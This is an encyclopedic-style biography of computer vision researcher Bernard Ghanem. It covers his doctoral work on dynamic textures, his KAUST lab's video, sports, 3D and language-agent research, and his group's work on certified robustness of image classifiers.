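# Bernard Ghanem: from doctoral work at Illinois to the Image and Video Understanding Lab at KAUST

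## Studies in Beirut and Illinois and a research post in Singapore, to 2012

Bernard Ghanem researches computer vision and machine learning at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. According to his KAUST staff profile, *Bernard Ghanem*, he is a professor of electrical and computer engineering, heads the Image and Video Understanding Lab (IVUL) and chairs the university's Center of Excellence for Generative AI (the GenAI Center).

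Computer vision is the study of how computers can extract information from images and video. A computer receives an image as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel, and nothing in the grid marks where a person ends and the wall behind begins. Most researchers in the field now use neural networks, models with many adjustable numbers (weights) set by training on examples. Researchers compare new methods with old ones on a benchmark, a shared dataset with a fixed test and score. Ghanem's early work came just before neural networks became dominant in the field, and it relied on statistical models whose structure he and his colleagues chose by hand.

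Ghanem earned a bachelor's degree from the American University of Beirut in 2005, then a master's degree (2008) and a doctorate (2010) in electrical and computer engineering from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. KAUST lists his bachelor's subject as computer and communications engineering, while the University of Illinois profile *Bernard Ghanem* lists it as electrical and computer engineering. According to KAUST, while at Illinois he held the James M. Henderson Fellowship in 2006–07 and a Computational Science and Engineering Fellowship from 2007 to 2009.

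His adviser was Narendra Ahuja, who had taught at Illinois since 1979 and ran the Computer Vision and Robotics Lab there. Ahuja had long been interested in texture. His doctorate dealt with mosaic models of images, and General Electric built his texture models into its flight simulators, according to the University of Illinois' *Narendra Ahuja*.

### The thesis on dynamic textures

Ghanem's doctoral thesis, *Dynamic textures* (2010), was about video of patterns that repeat in space and move in a statistically steady way, such as water, smoke, foliage, a flock of birds, or a distant crowd. A program that handles these dynamic textures well could monitor traffic, warn of fires, or transfer smoke from one scene to another. The usual methods of analysing motion work poorly on them. Tracking every particle of smoke is infeasible, and optical flow, which estimates where each point in a frame moves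 in the next, works best when neighbouring points move together smoothly, which they don't in flames.

The common answer at the time was the linear dynamical system, which Doretto, Chiuso and colleagues, in *Dynamic Textures*, wrote as two equations:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + v(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + w(t)

Here y(t) is the image at time t, a long list of pixel values, and x(t) is a hidden state, a much shorter list. The matrix A carries the state forward one step, and the matrix C turns the state into an image. Each column of C is a fixed picture, and the state specifies how much of each picture to mix in. The terms v(t) and w(t) are random noise, which keeps the motion from dying out or repeating. In the greyscale experiments, an image had 170 by 110 pixels, or 18,700 numbers, while the state had between 10 and 50. Once a computer has estimated A, C and the noise from a short clip, it can produce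 new frames indefinitely.

Ghanem objected that this models the changing brightness of individual pixels and makes no use of the coherence of the motion as a whole. That slightly overstates the problem, since the columns of C are whole pictures and the pixels share one state. But mixing fixed pictures is an awkward way to describe something that slides across the frame, because the system has no variable for displacement.

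The alternative that Ghanem and Ahuja had published three years earlier uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). Suppose a one-dimensional image has 8 pixels, all dark except the first: 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0. The lowest-frequency wave that is not constant completes one cycle over the 8 pixels, so each pixel covers 360/8 = 45 degrees. For this image, that wave has amplitude 1 and phase 0. Moving the dot one pixel to the right leaves the amplitude at 1 but changes the phase to −45 degrees, and moving it another pixel changes the phase to −90. For any 8-pixel pattern, a shift of d pixels to the right changes the phase of the wave with k cycles by −45 × k × d degrees and leaves its amplitude unchanged, as long as whatever leaves at the right edge comes back in at the left. The motion can therefore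 be read from the phase, whereas in the pixel values the dot's move shows up only as one number falling and another rising.

Angles wrap around, so the raw difference between two of them can be misleading. When the dot moves from the fourth pixel (−135 degrees) to the fifth (which a computer will report as +180), the raw difference is +315 degrees, although the dot has moved one pixel as before. In *Phase Based Modelling of Dynamic Textures*, Ghanem and Ahuja (2007) add or subtract full turns until the difference lies between −180 and +180, which restores −45 here. They then compress the resulting series with principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which data vary most. A still background adds a nearly constant term to the transform, so it has little effect on the compressed model and does not need to be cropped out first.

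Real smoke does not slide rigidly across the frame, but the paper gave two pieces of evidence that phase still carries most of what matters. In the first, an existing algorithm started from a hybrid image, with the phase of an ocean image and the amplitude of a fire image, and recovered the ocean in 250 rounds. The second was that phase varied far more over time than amplitude in the paper's videos, since capturing 80 percent of its variation took many more principal components.

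In the main recognition test, the program had to assign each of 147 clips, all 20 frames long, to one of 17 kinds of texture. The phase model got 95.2 percent right and the linear dynamical system 46.3 percent. This gap somewhat overstates the phase model's advantage. The authors compiled the videos themselves, the test clips came from unused parts of the training videos, and the linear system does better when test clips are about as long as the training clips, which these were not. A second test is stronger evidence, though small. It used 141 clips from seven videos not used in training, and only four classes. The phase model got 87 percent of all clips right and the linear system 61 percent. Both recognised every smoke clip. The phase model also made no mistakes on fire or grass, where the linear system scored 87.5 and 44.4 percent, and on water it led by 81 percent to 77.

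Most of the advantage comes from grass, for which the phase model had one training video. The two are close on water, the class with the most training videos. The phase model was also faster, taking about 30 seconds for a 30-frame clip, compared with three minutes for the other.

By 2010 Ghanem had concluded that no single model would work for all dynamic textures. In his thesis, he describes them as varying in what their repeating elements look like, how those elements are arranged and layered, and how they move. He proposes three models, each for a certain range of textures, and does not claim that together they cover every kind. He does not name the models in the abstract, but the phase model and two others that he published with Ahuja fit the description.

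Ghanem and Ahuja (2008), in *Extracting a Fluid Dynamic Texture and the Background from Video*, try to separate a moving fluid, such as smoke, from the still scene behind it. They treat each pixel as a weighted average of fluid and background, and use the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow to judge which changes between frames are likely. Because the model can also generate video, a user can set the same fluid against another background or make it denser. Ghanem and Ahuja (2011), in *Modeling Dynamic Swarms*, cover herds and flocks, where the animals are large enough to make out individually and each moves much as its near neighbours do. The program learns the layout of the animals together with their joint motion.

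Ghanem also used the three dimensions to criticise the field's tests. In *Maximum Margin Distance Learning for Dynamic Texture Recognition*, Ghanem and Ahuja (2010) measured how far apart two videos lie along each dimension and had a program learn how much weight to give each distance. Appearance counted most for some classes and motion for others. The method beat earlier ones on the standard benchmark, from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), but the weights also showed that the benchmark offered little variety along the three dimensions, so a high score on it proved less than it seemed to. Ghanem and Ahuja built a richer benchmark, DynTex++, from an existing collection of raw video. Other researchers adopted it, and later methods have scored above 98 percent on it.

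Ghanem also continued to use linear dynamical systems. In the same year, *Sparse Coding of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Ghanem and Ahuja, 2010) described a new video as a combination of a few such systems from a stored dictionary. This method did better than conventional recognition methods when something blocked part of the view.

### Fashion Latte and the move to Singapore

According to KAUST, Ghanem stayed at Illinois as a postdoctoral fellow in 2010, after his doctorate, and became a senior research scientist at the Advanced Digital Sciences Center (ADSC) in 2011. ADSC is a research centre in Singapore that the University of Illinois runs with the Singaporean state agency A*STAR.

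Ghanem took with him a start-up, Fashion Latte, which he had founded in 2008 with Sanketh Shetty and Esther Resendiz, two colleagues from Ahuja's lab. It was an image-based search engine for clothes. Mashayek (2016), in *University student creates personal shopper technology*, describes how they built the prototype in a ten-week university competition, which they won. They gathered photographs and descriptions from the catalogues of large stores such as Macy's, and kept to women's wear because their market analysis indicated that women bought far more online than men. A shopper could start from one dress and search for similar ones that were cheaper or had a different neckline. The search could also use features that no shop had described.

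Ghanem passed the technology to ADSC, where Vassilios Vonikakis and others turned it into a product named FashionMatch. Mashayek dates the licence to 2010, but also reports Vonikakis's recollection that Ghanem transferred the rights when he came to Singapore, and calls Ghanem a graduate student in 2016, so the year is uncertain. The Singapore engineers made FashionMatch work on snapshots, which have shadows and cluttered backgrounds, unlike clean, well-posed catalogue photographs. Schiess (2016), in *Researchers develop powerful fashion-optimized image search tool*, reports a grant of $285,000 from A*STAR and licences to five companies. One of the two teams behind the product worked from another researcher's algorithm, so it is hard to say how much of Ghanem's original technology remained in the product those companies licensed.

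### Football, and taking the camera out of the picture

At ADSC, Ghanem worked mainly with Ahuja on semantic video analysis, which uses software to recognise what is happening in a scene. ADSC dates the project's funding to August 2011. The two chose sport as the first application, arguing that coaches lacked the tools that security and military users already had.

Before any of that, the software has to correct for the camera, which pans, tilts and zooms, so that a player who stands still drifts across the screen. "There can be no camera movement whatsoever," Ghanem says in the University of Illinois' *New registration method improves sports video analysis* (2011). Video registration removes the movement by mapping every frame onto one fixed set of coordinates, such as a plan of the pitch. The standard method picks out points in two frames, matches them, and draws random samples of the matches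 until it finds a camera movement that fits most of them. It needs an assumption about how many matches will be wrong, and a field full of running players makes that assumption unreliable. Ghanem and Ahuja assumed only that the errors would be sparse, meaning that most of the picture would fit. Their method was 8 to 30 percent more accurate than the standard one, though not yet quite as fast.

The best account of what the group built on this is a workshop paper on American football. Atmosukarto, Ghanem and colleagues (2013), in *Automatic Recognition of Offensive Team Formation in American Football Plays*, wanted to spare coaches the hours they spend labelling clips. Their program first registers the frames and stitches them into one panorama of the empty field. For frame k and field position j the model is

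I(k,j) = u(k) v(j) + E(k,j)

where I is the observed pixel, v the panorama, u the overall brightness of the frame, and E whatever is left over. The program looks for the solution with the smallest total absolute value of E, which favours an E that is zero almost everywhere. The players take up few pixels, so they end up in E while the painted lines and logos go into v.

Four steps follow:

1. Find the moment just before the play starts, when the players move least.
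2. Find the line of scrimmage, where the teams face each other, as the strip with the densest crowd of players.
3. Pick out the attacking team as the side that stands closer together.
4. Classify its formation from the way the players are spread out.

The first step came within a second of an expert's choice in 95 percent of 274 clips. The second was right about 98 percent of the time, to within a yard on standard video and six inches on high definition, though for this test the authors supplied the correct starting frame by hand. The fourth was much less accurate, telling three broad formations apart 67 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for blind guessing. Accuracy was 36 percent among the five variants of one formation, the Shotgun, and 31 percent for a single classifier covering all eight types. Some variants differ by the position of one player, and the authors had only 19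 examples of the rarest. The paper won the workshop's best paper award. *Automated Pre-Play Analysis of American Football Formations Using Deep Learning* later used neural networks to reach 84.8 percent on formations, starting from an overhead image of the field.

The group showed its prototype, AutoScout, to experts in the United States in December 2011 and to coaching staff from football teams there a year later. By October 2014, AutoScout had become a start-up in the Illinois university research park, according to ADSC. Ahuja was a co-founder.

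Ghanem had changed employers well before then. KAUST lists him as a research scientist from 2012, and according to ADSC's project news, he moved in February of that year but stayed on in Singapore as an adjunct senior research scientist. This explains why the football paper gives his address as KAUST although the project belonged to ADSC. The other dates in his early career are mostly known only by year, from KAUST's profiles, but the Illinois library's record dates his doctoral thesis to May 2010.

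## The Image and Video Understanding Lab and its work on video and 3D scenes, from 2012

Ghanem first heard of KAUST at a computer vision conference in the United States, where a director from the university invited him to visit, according to his KAUST faculty profile. He has worked there since 2012, but no document gives a founding date for IVUL. KAUST's online news about the lab begins in May 2014 with a routine item about workshop committees, so the lab is probably older than that.

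The dates of his promotions are uncertain too. *WEP 2014*, a copy of a KAUST web page that seems to date from early 2014, lists him as an assistant professor, as does Weche's article *Computer vision* from May 2015. He is not among the ten people in KAUST's *2017 promoted faculty recognized* (2017). Turosienski's *Teaching algorithms to see* calls him an associate professor in October 2018, and KAUST still used that title in December 2020. Academic Positions' *Teaching Computers How to See the World* calls him a full professor in September 2022. He therefore became an associate professor between May 2015 and October 2018, and a full professor between December 2020 and September 2022.

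IVUL was part of KAUST's Visual Computing Center, whose work ranged from building cameras to displaying simulation results. KAUST's *Internship Opportunities* describes this range as a pipeline, in which IVUL worked out what images and videos contain. In 2019 the lab presented its research in three strands: video understanding, vision for automation, and the fundamentals of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers). Ghanem kept the same division in a later talk for students, *Research at the Image and Video Understanding Lab (IVUL)*. Vision for automation covers self-driving cars and drones, and the deep learning strand includes optimisation methods and the robustness of neural networks.

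### Finding actions in long videos

Most action-recognition benchmarks of the early 2010s consisted of short clips already cut to fit a single action, so a program only had to name the action. Real footage has long stretches in which nothing relevant happens. In *ActivityNet* (2015), Fabian Caba Heilbron, Victor Escorcia, Ghanem and Juan Carlos Niebles collected 849 hours of untrimmed web video covering 203 everyday activities, with an average of 137 videos each. Paid online workers marked when each activity started and ended. Google supported the project with a Faculty Research Award in February 2015, according to KAUST.

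The hardest task on ActivityNet is temporal detection, in which a program must name an activity and give its start and end times. Each guess is scored by dividing the time it shares with the true event by the total time the two cover. Suppose someone washes dishes from second 10 to second 20, and the program guesses 12 to 22. The two intervals share 8 seconds (12 to 20) and together cover 12 seconds (10 to 22), so the score is 8/12, or about 0.67.

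Whether 0.67 is good enough depends on the threshold. ActivityNet's organisers average the results over ten thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and this guess counts as correct at the four lowest. The same timing error lowers the score much more for short events. If the dishwashing had lasted from 10 to 12, a guess that was also two seconds late (12 to 14) would score zero. At the 0.95 threshold, a program can misjudge the end of a ten-second event by only about half a second, an error that a careful human annotator could easily make.

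The lab held the first ActivityNet challenge in 2016 at CVPR, the largest computer vision conference, and the contest ran every year until 2022. Progress was slow by the standards of the field. In 2020 Mengmeng Xu, Ghanem and colleagues reported an average of 34.1 percent in *G-TAD*. They cut each video into snippets and linked each snippet to its neighbours in time and to others with similar content, so that a program could use related moments far apart in the video.

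Four years later, *End-to-End Temporal Action Detection with 1B Parameters Across 1000 Frames*, by Shuming Liu, Ghanem and colleagues, reached about 42 percent. Earlier programs mostly worked in two stages. One network, trained beforehand and left unchanged, extracted features from the video, and a second network used those features to detect actions. Training both together needs a lot of memory. Liu's group inserted small trainable modules into the first network and left the rest fixed, which let them use a network with a billion weights and feed it 1,536 frames at a time. The lab also released OpenTAD, a toolbox that put 14 detection methods and eight datasets into one framework at its launch in March 2024. Before that, differences in data preparation often made published scores hard to compare.

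### Tracking objects and following football

An object-tracking program is given a box around something in the first frame of a video and has to keep a box around it in later frames. Ghanem worked on this problem with Ahuja and others around the time he moved to KAUST. In *Robust Visual Tracking via Structured Multi-Task Sparse Learning* (2013), Tianzhu Zhang, Ghanem and colleagues represented the image at each possible new position as a combination of a few stored pictures of the object. Neural networks then outperformed such methods, but they needed far more labelled video than was available for tracking.

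Matthias Müller, Adel Bibi and colleagues, including Ghanem, built *TrackingNet* (2018), a dataset for training and testing programs that track objects in video. It has more than 30,000 videos and 14 million boxes marking the objects' positions. A tracker produced most of the boxes. The group took an existing Google dataset with about one human-labelled box per second and ran the tracker forwards and backwards from each label to fill in the frames between, so the training data must include some of the tracker's errors. They kept the answers for about 500 test videos private so that nobody could tune a program to them.

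At first, existing neural trackers gained only a little, at most 1.7 percent, from further training on part of TrackingNet's data. The best tracker in the original comparison had a success score of about 61 percent, and later ones have passed 85. TrackingNet gave the later trackers enough video to train on, but its own contribution is hard to separate out because better network designs account for much of the rise.

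*SoccerNet* returned to the subject of Ghanem's work in Singapore, with a different kind of football and much more data. Silvio Giancola, Mohieddine Amine, Tarek Dghaily and Ghanem (2018) gathered 500 complete matches from the main European leagues, 764 hours in all, and marked 6,637 goals, cards and substitutions, about one every seven minutes. Because a goal happens at an instant, they replaced the overlap score with a tolerance of between 5 and 60 seconds around the true moment. Their best baseline averaged 49.7 percent. In 2021, *SoccerNet-v2*, a joint project with the University of Liège in Belgium, extended the labels on the same matches to 17 kinds of event.

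Later tasks went beyond finding events. Vladimir Somers and colleagues, including Ghanem, published *SoccerNet Game State Reconstruction* in 2024. The task is to turn a television broadcast into an overhead map of the pitch with each player's position, team and shirt number. The program must work out where the camera is pointing in every frame, the problem that Ghanem and Ahuja had tackled for American football. The dataset has 200 clips of 30 seconds and more than 2.36 million player positions.

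The 2025 SoccerNet challenges, the fifth annual round, had four tasks:

- spotting actions on the ball and assigning them to a team;
- estimating how far each part of the picture is from the camera;
- judging fouls and their severity from several camera angles;
- game state reconstruction.

The foul task came from work by Jan Held of Liège, with Ghanem as a co-author, on a video assistant for referees. Giancola, now a research scientist in the lab, also works in a new FIFA research institute at KAUST, according to KAUST's *Profiles*.

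### Video from the wearer's point of view

Ghanem's part in Ego4D was much smaller than in ActivityNet. Ego4D was a consortium of Facebook's research division and 13 universities and labs in nine countries, and Kristen Grauman is the first author of its main paper. Volunteers wore cameras while they went about their lives, and the collection has 3,670 hours of video from 931 people. One aim was a device that could answer questions about the wearer's past, such as where the keys are. Academic Positions opens its profile of Ghanem with that example.

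The KAUST team recorded video in Saudi Arabia and worked on finding every moment when the camera wearer did a given activity. One of the lab's action detectors was the starting point for this task. The bibliography site dblp lists 86 authors for the journal version of the paper, at least four of them from IVUL: Ghanem, Mengmeng Xu, Chen Zhao and Merey Ramazanova.

Three of the four also co-wrote Ego-Exo4D, which had 101 authors and was again led by Grauman. It records people doing skilled activities, such as cooking, dancing or repairing a bicycle, with a camera they wear and several fixed cameras around the scene. The published version covers 740 people in 13 cities and has 1,286 hours of video, counting all cameras. Pairing the two kinds of view could help a program learn from an ordinary instructional film and then advise someone wearing smart glasses.

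Ramazanova has since worked on the problem of missing inputs. A model trained on both sound and pictures can do badly if the camera's wearer turns off the microphone for privacy or a sensor fails. In *Test-Time Adaptation for Combating Missing Modalities in Egocentric Videos* (2025), Ramazanova, Ghanem and colleagues adjust the model while it is in use instead of retraining it.

### Simulated drones and deep graph networks

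In its automation work, the lab struggled to get data at all, because a drone that learns by trial and error breaks things. Sim4CV, which Müller and colleagues published in 2018, is a simulator built on the Unreal game engine, with cars, drones and animated people in city and suburban settings. Because the software places every object itself, it can label each image exactly and at no extra cost. KAUST gives two case studies, a drone that follows a moving object and a car that learns to drive. The simulator grew out of a 2016 project in which Müller, Neil Smith and Ghanem also released 123 videos totaling more than 110,000 frames. Real drones shot 115 of the videos, and the other eight came from the simulator.

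The best-known experiment from this strand was in drone racing. According to Turosienski, a trained network beat novice and intermediate human pilots in a simulated race through gates. Müller and colleagues report in *Teaching UAVs to Race* (2018) that the network learned by imitating recorded flights, which is less independent than Turosienski's description of a program that trained itself without direct human supervision. They added artificially shifted camera views, each paired with the steering needed to get back on course, because a network trained only on good flying never learns to recover from a mistake.

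A policy learned in a simulator often fails outside it, where light and surfaces look different. Müller, Alexey Dosovitskiy, Ghanem and Vladlen Koltun addressed this problem in *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction* (2018). One network converts the camera image into a map of road and not-road. A second, trained only in simulation, uses that map to choose points to drive towards, and an ordinary controller does the steering. The second network never receives raw images, so differences in appearance between the simulator and the real world affect it less. The system drove a one-fifth-scale truck outdoors without further training. Most self-driving researchers now use simulators other than Sim4CV, such as CARLA.

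A car or robot also has to interpret 3D data, which often comes from a laser scanner as a point cloud, a long list of positions in space. Unlike the pixels in a photograph, these points don't form a regular grid. One solution is a graph network, which links each point to its nearest neighbours. In every layer, the network updates each point's description using those of its neighbours. Networks for photographs had grown to more than 100 layers by then, while most graph networks had three or four, and adding more usually made them worse.

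One reason is that repeated mixing makes all the points look alike. Suppose three points in a row have values 9, 0 and 0, and each layer replaces every value with the average of the point and its direct neighbours. The values are 4.5, 3 and 0 after one layer, and 3.75, 2.5 and 1.5 after two. The gap between the first and last points halves with each layer, from 9 to 4.5 to 2.25, and is below 0.01 after ten. A real network also applies learned weights, so the effect is not this regular, but the tendency is the same.

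The other reason is that the error signal used in training can fade before it reaches the early layers. The signal passes backwards through the network and determines how each layer's weights change, but every layer also rescales it. If each layer halves the signal, less than four billionths of it is left after 28 layers, and the early layers learn almost nothing.

In *DeepGCNs* (2019), Guohao Li, Müller, Ali Thabet and Ghanem borrowed a remedy from networks for photographs, the skip connection:

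x(l+1) = x(l) + F(x(l))

Here x(l) is the description of the points at layer l and F is the layer's computation. Each layer now adds a correction to what it received instead of replacing it. This preserves the differences between points and gives the error signal a direct path back through the layers that does not shrink it. The group also let the deeper layers skip some of the nearest neighbours and link to points further away, so each point could draw on a wider area without extra computation.

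They tested this on laser scans of office buildings, where the program had to label every point as wall, chair, table and so on. The measure was again overlap divided by combined extent, counted in points. Their networks, with up to 56 layers, beat the previous best by 3.7 percentage points. Removing the skip connections from a 28-layer version lowered the score by about 12 percentage points, which is stronger evidence that the connections were responsible for the improvement. Two years later Li, Müller, Ghanem and Koltun trained a graph network with 1,001 layers on a single graphics card by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them.

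Depth turned out to matter less for 3D scans than DeepGCNs might suggest. In *PointNeXt* (2022), Guocheng Qian, Ghanem and colleagues enlarged a simpler design from 2017 and trained it with modern methods. It scored 74.9 percent on the same office scans, compared with about 60 for DeepGCNs. They concluded that much of the progress credited to network design had come from better training and larger models. The lab's recent 3D work is mostly about reconstructing scenes from photographs. In *3D Convex Splatting* (2025), Held, Ghanem and colleagues build a scene from many small convex shapes, which fit flat walls and hard edges better than the soft blobs of earlier methods.

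### Language-model agents and when a video model should reason

Guohao Li's move from graph networks to language models led to the lab's most visible work outside computer vision. Li, Hasan Hammoud and colleagues, with Ghanem as last author, published *CAMEL* in 2023. *CAMEL* has two copies of a chat model work on a task together. A person supplies an idea, such as a program for trading shares, and two roles, such as trader and programmer. One copy gives instructions in the first role, and the other carries them out in the second. Fixed opening instructions help keep the copies on track, but the two sometimes swapped roles or repeatedly thanked each other and said goodbye.

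The group combined 50 roles for each side with ten tasks per pair to generate 25,000 conversations for others to study or train on. In a test on 100 tasks, human raters preferred the pair's solution 76 percent of the time and a single answer from the same model 10 percent of the time, with the rest ties. The gap probably overstates the method's advantage, because GPT-4, a stronger model, condensed each conversation into one answer before the raters saw it.

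Li continued this line in *OWL* (2025), on which Ghanem is one of 16 authors. The system has a planner that divides a task into parts, a coordinator that assigns them, and workers with tools for searching the web, running code and similar jobs. To move to a new field, a user changes the workers and keeps the planner. OWL scored 69.7 percent on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need several steps and tools, about two points more than OpenAI's Deep Research. The authors also trained an open model with 32 billion parameters to do the planning, which raised its score from 36.4 to 52.7 percent. General-purpose agents have since beaten both scores.

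*VideoAuto-R1* (2026) applies language models to video, the lab's original subject. Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which takes time and computing power. Shuming Liu and colleagues found that on questions about videos, models trained to reason often did as well or better when they answered directly. They trained a model to answer, reason, then answer again, and rewarded it for getting both answers right. In use, the model stops after the first answer if its confidence is high enough. This cut the average response from 149 tokens (words or parts of words) to 44 while matching or beating the best comparable models. The model reasoned more often on questions that needed several steps of inference than on questions about what was visible. Liu is Ghanem's doctoral student but was also an intern at Meta, and most of the 23 authors are from outside KAUST.

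### Collaborators and former members

By late 2026 KAUST listed four research scientists, eight postdoctoral fellows and 15 students in the lab. Colombia has been an important source of recruits. Escorcia had studied there under Niebles, the outside co-author of *ActivityNet*, and several later students came from the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá, where Ghanem's frequent co-author Pablo Arbeláez works. Marc Van Droogenbroeck and Anthony Cioppa at Liège have worked with the lab on football and 3D reconstruction. Within KAUST, Ghanem has published with Peter Wonka on 3D scenes and with Jürgen Schmidhuber on groups of cooperating models. His work with Philip Torr's group at Oxford is mainly on robustness and safety.

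Many former members have gone into industry. Escorcia is a research scientist at the Samsung AI Center in Cambridge, England. Humam Alwassel, who worked on action detection and helped run the ActivityNet challenges, joined the Riyadh company Intelmatix in 2023 as a principal machine learning scientist. Hammoud is on the technical staff of OpenAI, although KAUST still lists him among its doctoral students. Chen Zhao, who worked on Ego4D and much of the later research on long videos, announced a move to a professorship at the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen for spring 2026.

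## Work on robust neural networks and safe language models, from 2018

A neural network can classify photographs well and still fail when someone changes the pixel values by tiny, carefully chosen amounts. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described such inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and called them indistinguishable from regular examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that networks fail on these inputs mainly because they behave largely linearly, which lets many small changes add up. Suppose one output is a sum over 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of +1 or −1. Raising every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering every other pixel by 0.01 increases the output by 100.

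A common defence is to generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network to answer them correctly. This can make the network harder to fool, but testing can only show that it resists the attacks tried so far, and stronger attacks later broke many published defences. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that the network's answer will stay the same under any attack, including those not yet invented, as long as the change to the input is within a stated limit.

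Two members of Ghanem's group, Adel Bibi and Motasem Alfarra, led or co-led most of its work on this problem. Bibi later moved to Oxford, where he and Philip Torr continued to publish with Ghanem. Ghanem is usually listed last or near the end of the author list, as senior researchers in the field tend to be.

### Formulas for the effect of random noise

Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem (2018), in *Analytic Expressions for Probabilistic Moments of PL-DNN with Gaussian Input*, began with random changes, which are easier to analyse than chosen ones. They took a small network with a linear step, a ReLU and another linear step. A ReLU passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. If the noise on the input is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve), so is the value z that reaches each ReLU. Call its average μ and its standard deviation σ. The average after the ReLU is then

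E[max(z, 0)] = μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ)

where Φ(t) is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below t, and φ(t) is the height of the curve at t. With μ = 1 and σ = 1, this gives 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.083. Without noise the value would be exactly 1. Noise raises the average because the ReLU cuts off the lowest values and keeps the highest. The network's average output is a weighted sum of such terms, so a computer can calculate it directly instead of running the network on thousands of noisy images.

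Most networks have more layers than this, so Bibi and colleagues chose one ReLU layer and replaced everything before and after it with a linear approximation. They tested the result on LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, against 75,000 noisy samples. For seven of the ten outputs, the formula's average was within 10 percent of the measured average. The variance formula gave roughly twice the true variance, partly because its derivation assumes that the input averages zero. Bibi and colleagues replied that a roughly constant error does little harm if the aim is only to make the variance larger or smaller.

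They also predicted how often a known attack would fool AlexNet, a larger network, and got 38.62 percent when the true figure was 38.70 percent. This was an easy test because they built the approximation around each attacked image and then added very little noise.

In *Network Moments* (2020), Alfadly, Bibi and colleagues derived a variance formula that did not need the zero-average assumption and gave much tighter estimates. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024), by other researchers, repeated some of the 2018 paper's experiments with a method that keeps the network's structure instead of approximating it, and came closer to the measured values. Two 2026 papers on the same problem, *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* and *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, also cite the 2018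 paper.

### From random noise to a guarantee

An attacker does not choose changes at random, so a formula for average behaviour is no guarantee. Randomized smoothing gets a guarantee from random noise by changing how the classifier works. The method did not come from Ghanem's group. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, credit Lecuyer and colleagues with proposing it as a provable defence and Li and colleagues with a stronger guarantee. They then proved the best guarantee possible for Gaussian noise when nothing is known about the network except how often it gives each answer. The procedure has four steps:

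1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Record the network's answer for the noisy image.
3. Repeat this many times and return the most common answer.
4. Estimate the probability of that answer (pA) and of the runner-up (pB), and calculate the certified radius R.

The radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, turning a share back into a point on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two points are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

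The size of a change, for comparison with R, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a radius of 1 covers turning one value from black to white, or changing each of 1,000 values by 8 brightness levels out of 255. A radius of 1.16 allows a change of less than one brightness level per value if the change is spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

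The guarantee holds because a small shift of the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies around it. In the worst case, the boundary between the two answers is flat and the attacker shifts the image straight towards it. If 99 percent of the copies fall on the right side, the boundary is 2.326 standard deviations away, which is a distance of 1.16 when the standard deviation is 0.5. A shift of 0.5 could then cut the majority to 91 percent, and it would take a shift of 1.16 to cut it to 50 percent.

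Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it by sampling. Ghanem's group typically used 100 noisy copies to pick the answer and another 100,000 to estimate its probability, with a 0.1 percent chance that the certificate is wrong. Sampling also limits the radius, because even if the network gives all 100,000 copies the same answer, the margin for statistical error keeps R below about 3.8σ. A network with σ fixed at 0.25 therefore can't certify a radius of 1.

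More noise allows larger radii, but it also hides what is in the picture. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of test images at a radius of 0.5, using a smoothed classifier that was right 67 percent of the time. For a radius of 3 they needed four times as much noise, which reduced accuracy to 44 percent, and they certified only 12 percent of the images.

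### Fitting the noise to the image

Cohen and colleagues used the same noise level σ for every image. An image far from any boundary could take more noise and get a larger radius, but that much noise might change the vote to a wrong answer for an image near a boundary. In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues searched for the σ that gives each image the largest radius. The search lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.368 for one image and raised it from 0.25 to 0.423 for another.

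Choosing σ separately for each image breaks the original proof, which assumes that σ is the same throughout the certified region. A slightly altered image would get its own σ, and perhaps a different answer. The group solved this by storing every earlier image with its answer and certified region. If a new image falls inside a stored region, the program gives it the stored answer. If it falls outside but its own region overlaps one with a different answer, the program shrinks the new region until the overlap is gone. In the paper's experiments, no regions with different answers overlapped.

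The group measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right with at least a given radius. For networks trained by Cohen's method, choosing σ per image without retraining raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 40.1 to 47.8 percent on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, and from 49.0 to 53.6 percent on ImageNet. When the group also chose σ per image during training, certified accuracy rose to 50.4 percent on CIFAR-10 and 58.4 percent on ImageNet.

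*ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) also lets the noise differ between pixels. The certified region had been a ball, which extends equally far in every direction and so can reach no further than the nearest misclassified input. Varying the noise by pixel makes the region an ellipsoid, which can extend further in the safer directions. In two dimensions, a circle of radius 1 might become an ellipse that reaches 1 unit along one axis and 4 along the other, with four times the area. ANCER searches for the largest-volume ellipsoid that contains the best ball.

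An attacker will choose the direction where the ellipsoid is narrowest, so the extra volume gives no protection against the worst case. A fairer measure of worst-case protection is the largest ball that fits inside the ellipsoid, and ANCER improved this too. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from the previous best of 66 percent to 77 percent on CIFAR-10, and from 62 percent to 70 percent on ImageNet. Francisco Eiras of Oxford, Alfarra and Bibi contributed equally to the paper.

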